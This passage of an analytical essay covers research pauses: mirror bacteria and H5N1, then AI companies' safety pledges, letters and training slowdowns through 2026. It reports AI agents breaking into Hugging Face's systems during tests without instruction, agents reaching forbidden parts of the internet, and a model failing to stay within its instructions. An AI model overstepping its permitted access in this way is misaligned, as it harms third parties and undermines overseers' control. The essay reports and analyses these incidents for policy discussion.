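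The most forceful measure so far is a footnote in the US policy of July 2026, which counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. This is what the preparation account would predict. The mirror-life warning had not produced a law of its own in 19 months, but it gave officials a specific item to add when they rewrote the rules on viruses for other reasons. Several of the people who wrote the warning want stronger measures. *Mirror Life*, which some of them wrote for Think Global Health, says that self-restraint by scientists is not enough, and Glass has called for laws against building mirror life.

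### Is the danger overstated?

Nobody has observed a complete mirror organism, so every claim about its behaviour is an inference. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author of the warning, said in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. This is a serious objection to confident predictions of extinction, but a weaker argument for building a mirror bacterium, because settling the question would mean creating the organism people fear.

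Other critics accept that the danger is possible but think it too remote to justify restrictions. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. But transistors had enormous uses, and it is hard to name anything people need a living mirror bacterium for. Flu researchers could also argue that their virus might arise naturally before anyone made it, but that argument doesn't apply to mirror bacteria because ordinary bacteria could not plausibly evolve into them.

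The useful products are individual mirror molecules. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that enzymes in the body break them down slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer. Those who issued the warning want to allow such drugs. The practical disagreement is over better tools for making mirror molecules in bulk, which would help drug companies but also bring a mirror cell closer. Banning those tools would stop work that chemists are doing now, while banning the finished organism would affect almost nobody today.

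### Why the cases turned out differently

| Case | Distance to the danger | Groups able to go ahead | What a researcher lost by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 | None, since the altered viruses existed | A small number of specialised laboratories, many with public funding | A year of work on a prominent result, and perhaps grants |
| Edited babies | A few years or less after 2015 | Many fertility clinics with help from a geneticist | The fame of being first |
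| Mirror bacteria | At least a decade from 2024 | None yet | A distant goal, while work on mirror drugs continued |

The number of capable groups matters most for embryo editing, because one birth is enough to break the agreement. If 1,000 clinics could edit embryos and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Flu researchers were few, knew one another and largely depended on the same funders. NIH had promised to observe their pause, so anyone who broke it would have risked losing funding as well as facing disapproval.

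In theory, the pause on mirror bacteria has the best chance of holding. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars to create a mirror bacterium. That is $17 million to $50 million a year, more than most laboratories could raise without a large funder, so funders should be able to prevent the work for now by refusing to support it. The cost will probably fall as methods improve and AI speeds some of them up, and by then a drug company may own most of the necessary tools.

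The flu researchers, like the biologists of 1974, stopped work they could have continued, but they stopped under pressure and did not accept that it was too dangerous. Adamala and her colleagues accepted that their experiment was too dangerous and gave it up when it was still at least ten years away.

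## AI researchers and their warnings, 2015–2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By September, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower progress. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had each held back some work, but no federal law limited how fast an American company could develop AI.

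### Two meetings and two letters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in January 2015. They signed an open letter asking for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and thousands of others added their names. The letter did not require signatories to give anything up. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, much of which it passed on as research grants.

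Two years later the institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar, choosing the venue to recall the biologists of 1975. The participants agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. The principles included cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on AI that improves itself. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, both signed. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but nobody could enforce them. Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers had not stopped any work to wait for a decision.

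In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the institute published a letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company stopped. Musk signed while he was setting up a competitor. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense then. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

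In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no particular action. In November of that year, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. ChatGPT had already alarmed politicians, so it is hard to tell how much the statement contributed to these steps.

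After May 2023, a researcher who worried about extinction could point out that the heads of the three best-known laboratories had publicly expressed the same worry. The companies still went on to train larger models, which suggests that fear of looking foolish was not the main thing keeping them from slowing down.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards the company would need before it went further with a model that had them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it fell behind on safety. Grace had suggested that a fire alarm may work as a promise people make in advance, while they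 are calm. Anthropic's policy was a promise of that kind, and the company's own tests served as the alarm.

Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, partly because it often could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds it had written. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests were too simple to show that the risk was high. A long trial in a working laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials ended, stronger models were available. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that people would be able to argue about every sign of advanced AI, and in this case Anthropic could not settle the argument about its own models.

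The other main reason was competition. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are taking the same precautions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the promise because of a forecast, since it admitted that no company had yet been in that position.

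### The break-in and the employees' letter

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cybersecurity, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged the following week that its models were responsible. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small.

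On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the automation of AI research if necessary. The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Anthropic publicly supported the letter. OpenAI replied that the world might need to slow AI down "at some point in the future" (CNA, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*).

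The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credits the number of signatures to the letter's careful wording, which let people agree that the world needed brakes without agreeing that it was time to use them. The same wording limits what can be inferred from the signatures. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who gave up experiments of their own, the employees asked a government to make preparations and could continue their work.

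### What the companies held back

The companies themselves announced most of the pauses that followed:

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August |
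| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools such as web browsers | From late September, with no end date |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage | At least six weeks, from November to January |

In mid-August 2026, Siegler compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, but pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

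OpenAI's September halt was much broader. News reports differed on which incident prompted it, but all described agents reaching parts of the internet they were not supposed to. OpenAI also shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions during tests. By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least part of the halt lasted no more than two months.

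### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

Amodei called for slower progress in an essay published on 12 September, for two reasons. The first was that since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

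He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company should give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments should try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Musk also supported the essay. He doubted that research would slow but thought companies could keep new abilities out of their public products, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

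Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to keep China down and preserve American dominance. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

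The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Governments made a similar promise about reactor accidents after Chernobyl.

### October to December

Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released new models on 9 November and went public ten days later. On 30 November, Amodei revealed the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model in a second essay (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He said he wanted to better protect the model from theft and better control its behaviour, and that no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to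 follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

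An invented example shows how such a wait would work. Suppose the first model takes 180 days to build and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would then take about

180 + 90 + 45 + … ≈ 360 days,

and the last few would arrive within hours of one another. A 60-day wait between generations adds 9 × 60 = 540 days, for a total of about 900. More importantly, nobody could ever go faster than one generation every 60 days, which would give people time to study each model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would bring the total to only about 490 days. The real effect would be smaller, because people could keep working during the wait with the help of older models.

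### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, added the comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which helps explain why. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Joliot-Curie faced a similar choice in 1939. An AI company that falls behind may also lose the revenue that pays for its research.

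A partial slowdown might still help, because the danger from AI probably depends on how many companies are near the frontier and how careful each one is. Anthropic worries that a careful company that falls behind also loses its influence over the others. But Anthropic's recent history somewhat supports a more hopeful view, since OpenAI and DeepMind adopted policies similar to its first Responsible Scaling Policy within months.

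Countries make the same argument about one another, usually that Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the American companies slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies waited six months longer to release their models, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

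Limits on computing power would take away more of the United States' lead, though less than people might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing as the one before. If a company's computing power normally grows fourfold every year, halving it sets the company back only six months. These estimates are uncertain, and Chinese companies could also steal unreleased American models. Still, the estimates weaken the claim that the United States can slow down only if China agrees to do the same.

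Any agreement would also need a way to check compliance. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Jakub Pachocki, who holds that post, suggested using *perplexity* in November. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough.

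Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* gives OpenAI's scores as 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity in the usual sense cannot fall below 1, so these figures must come from a related measure. Pachocki concedes that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. Companies would also need outside auditors, since each would report its own results. Disputes over verification delayed the nuclear test ban for years.

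### Objections to a slowdown

Amodei himself gave one of the best reasons against delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths, which are easier to predict than the disaster the delay is meant to prevent. He calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

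Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks even the slower pace Amodei wants is dangerous. He objects that Amodei would let officials shut down AI systems but doesn't explain who would control the officials. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep out newcomers. Legislators could reduce the second danger by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as Amodei proposes, but those developers would still have the most influence over the rules.

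Other critics think the companies have hardly slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it had planned to start pretraining or when it actually starts. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay is more likely to be real. The earlier disclosure also suggests that the November announcement was partly publicity. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and drawing others into the race.

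### Was July 2026 a fire alarm?

Influential people were already asking for ways to slow AI down before the break-in. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments to a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a day to say hello. That month Anthropic said the world should have the option of a temporary pause, and the creator of its programming tool Claude Code asked the major laboratories to consider one together. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Hassabis proposed an international body to set standards for AI. The employees' letter concerned the automation of AI research and did not mention the break-in. It is unclear whether anyone had started drafting it before the news came out.

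People did ask for stronger measures afterwards. In June Anthropic wanted the option to slow down, and by September Amodei wrote that the industry had to. He named the break-in as one of the two things that had convinced him. The break-in may also have affected how many people signed the letter, since the letter appeared only a week after the news.

The break-in probably explains more of what OpenAI did. Its August pauses were a direct response to the attack, and it stopped work again in September after further incidents. Anthropic, which had also found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, paused some training too. Google kept releasing models through the autumn. If the attack had influenced companies mainly by making it acceptable to slow down, Google should also have felt freer to do so. The difference suggests that companies were reacting to problems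 in their own systems.

Embedded evaluators may be the most lasting change in company practice. Anthropic had begun working with some by November, and OpenAI announced that it would allow at least some form of them, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. The preparation account explains this well, because organisations such as METR already had experience testing models. The employees had asked governments to develop a plan for slowing the whole industry, but nobody had made comparable preparations for that.

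Binding rules changed the least. California and New York had already passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans, and the September accord created no legal duties. Amodei was still asking Congress for a speed limit four months after the attack.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at a rival company, wrote that he signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This makes the letter a better candidate for a fire alarm than the break-in. Each worried employee learned from it that more than 1,000 others, including some of their bosses, were willing to say so publicly, even though it contained no new evidence about AI.

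Whether those employees had previously misjudged one another is a separate question. Many AI researchers were already worried. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. About 70% wanted researchers to give AI safety higher priority. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, but such a bias is unlikely to explain so large a majority.

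A 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues comes closer to testing for pluralistic ignorance. It asked researchers in natural language processing for their own opinions and for their guesses about what others in the field would say. About 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war. On some technical questions, the researchers badly misjudged their colleagues' views. Only about 17% believed that existing methods could solve practically every important problem in the field with enough data and computing power, but respondents guessed that nearly half did. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, however, and did not focus on the companies whose employees signed the 2026 letter.

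The letter provides a weak test of whether many employees had been hiding their worries because they thought they were alone. If they had, a public list of more than 1,100 names should have brought a rush of new signatures. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the day after publication, an increase of at most about a tenth. Some people may not have heard about the letter yet, and others may have feared for their jobs. But the organisers had circulated it inside the companies before publication, so many of the people most likely to sign had probably already had the chance.
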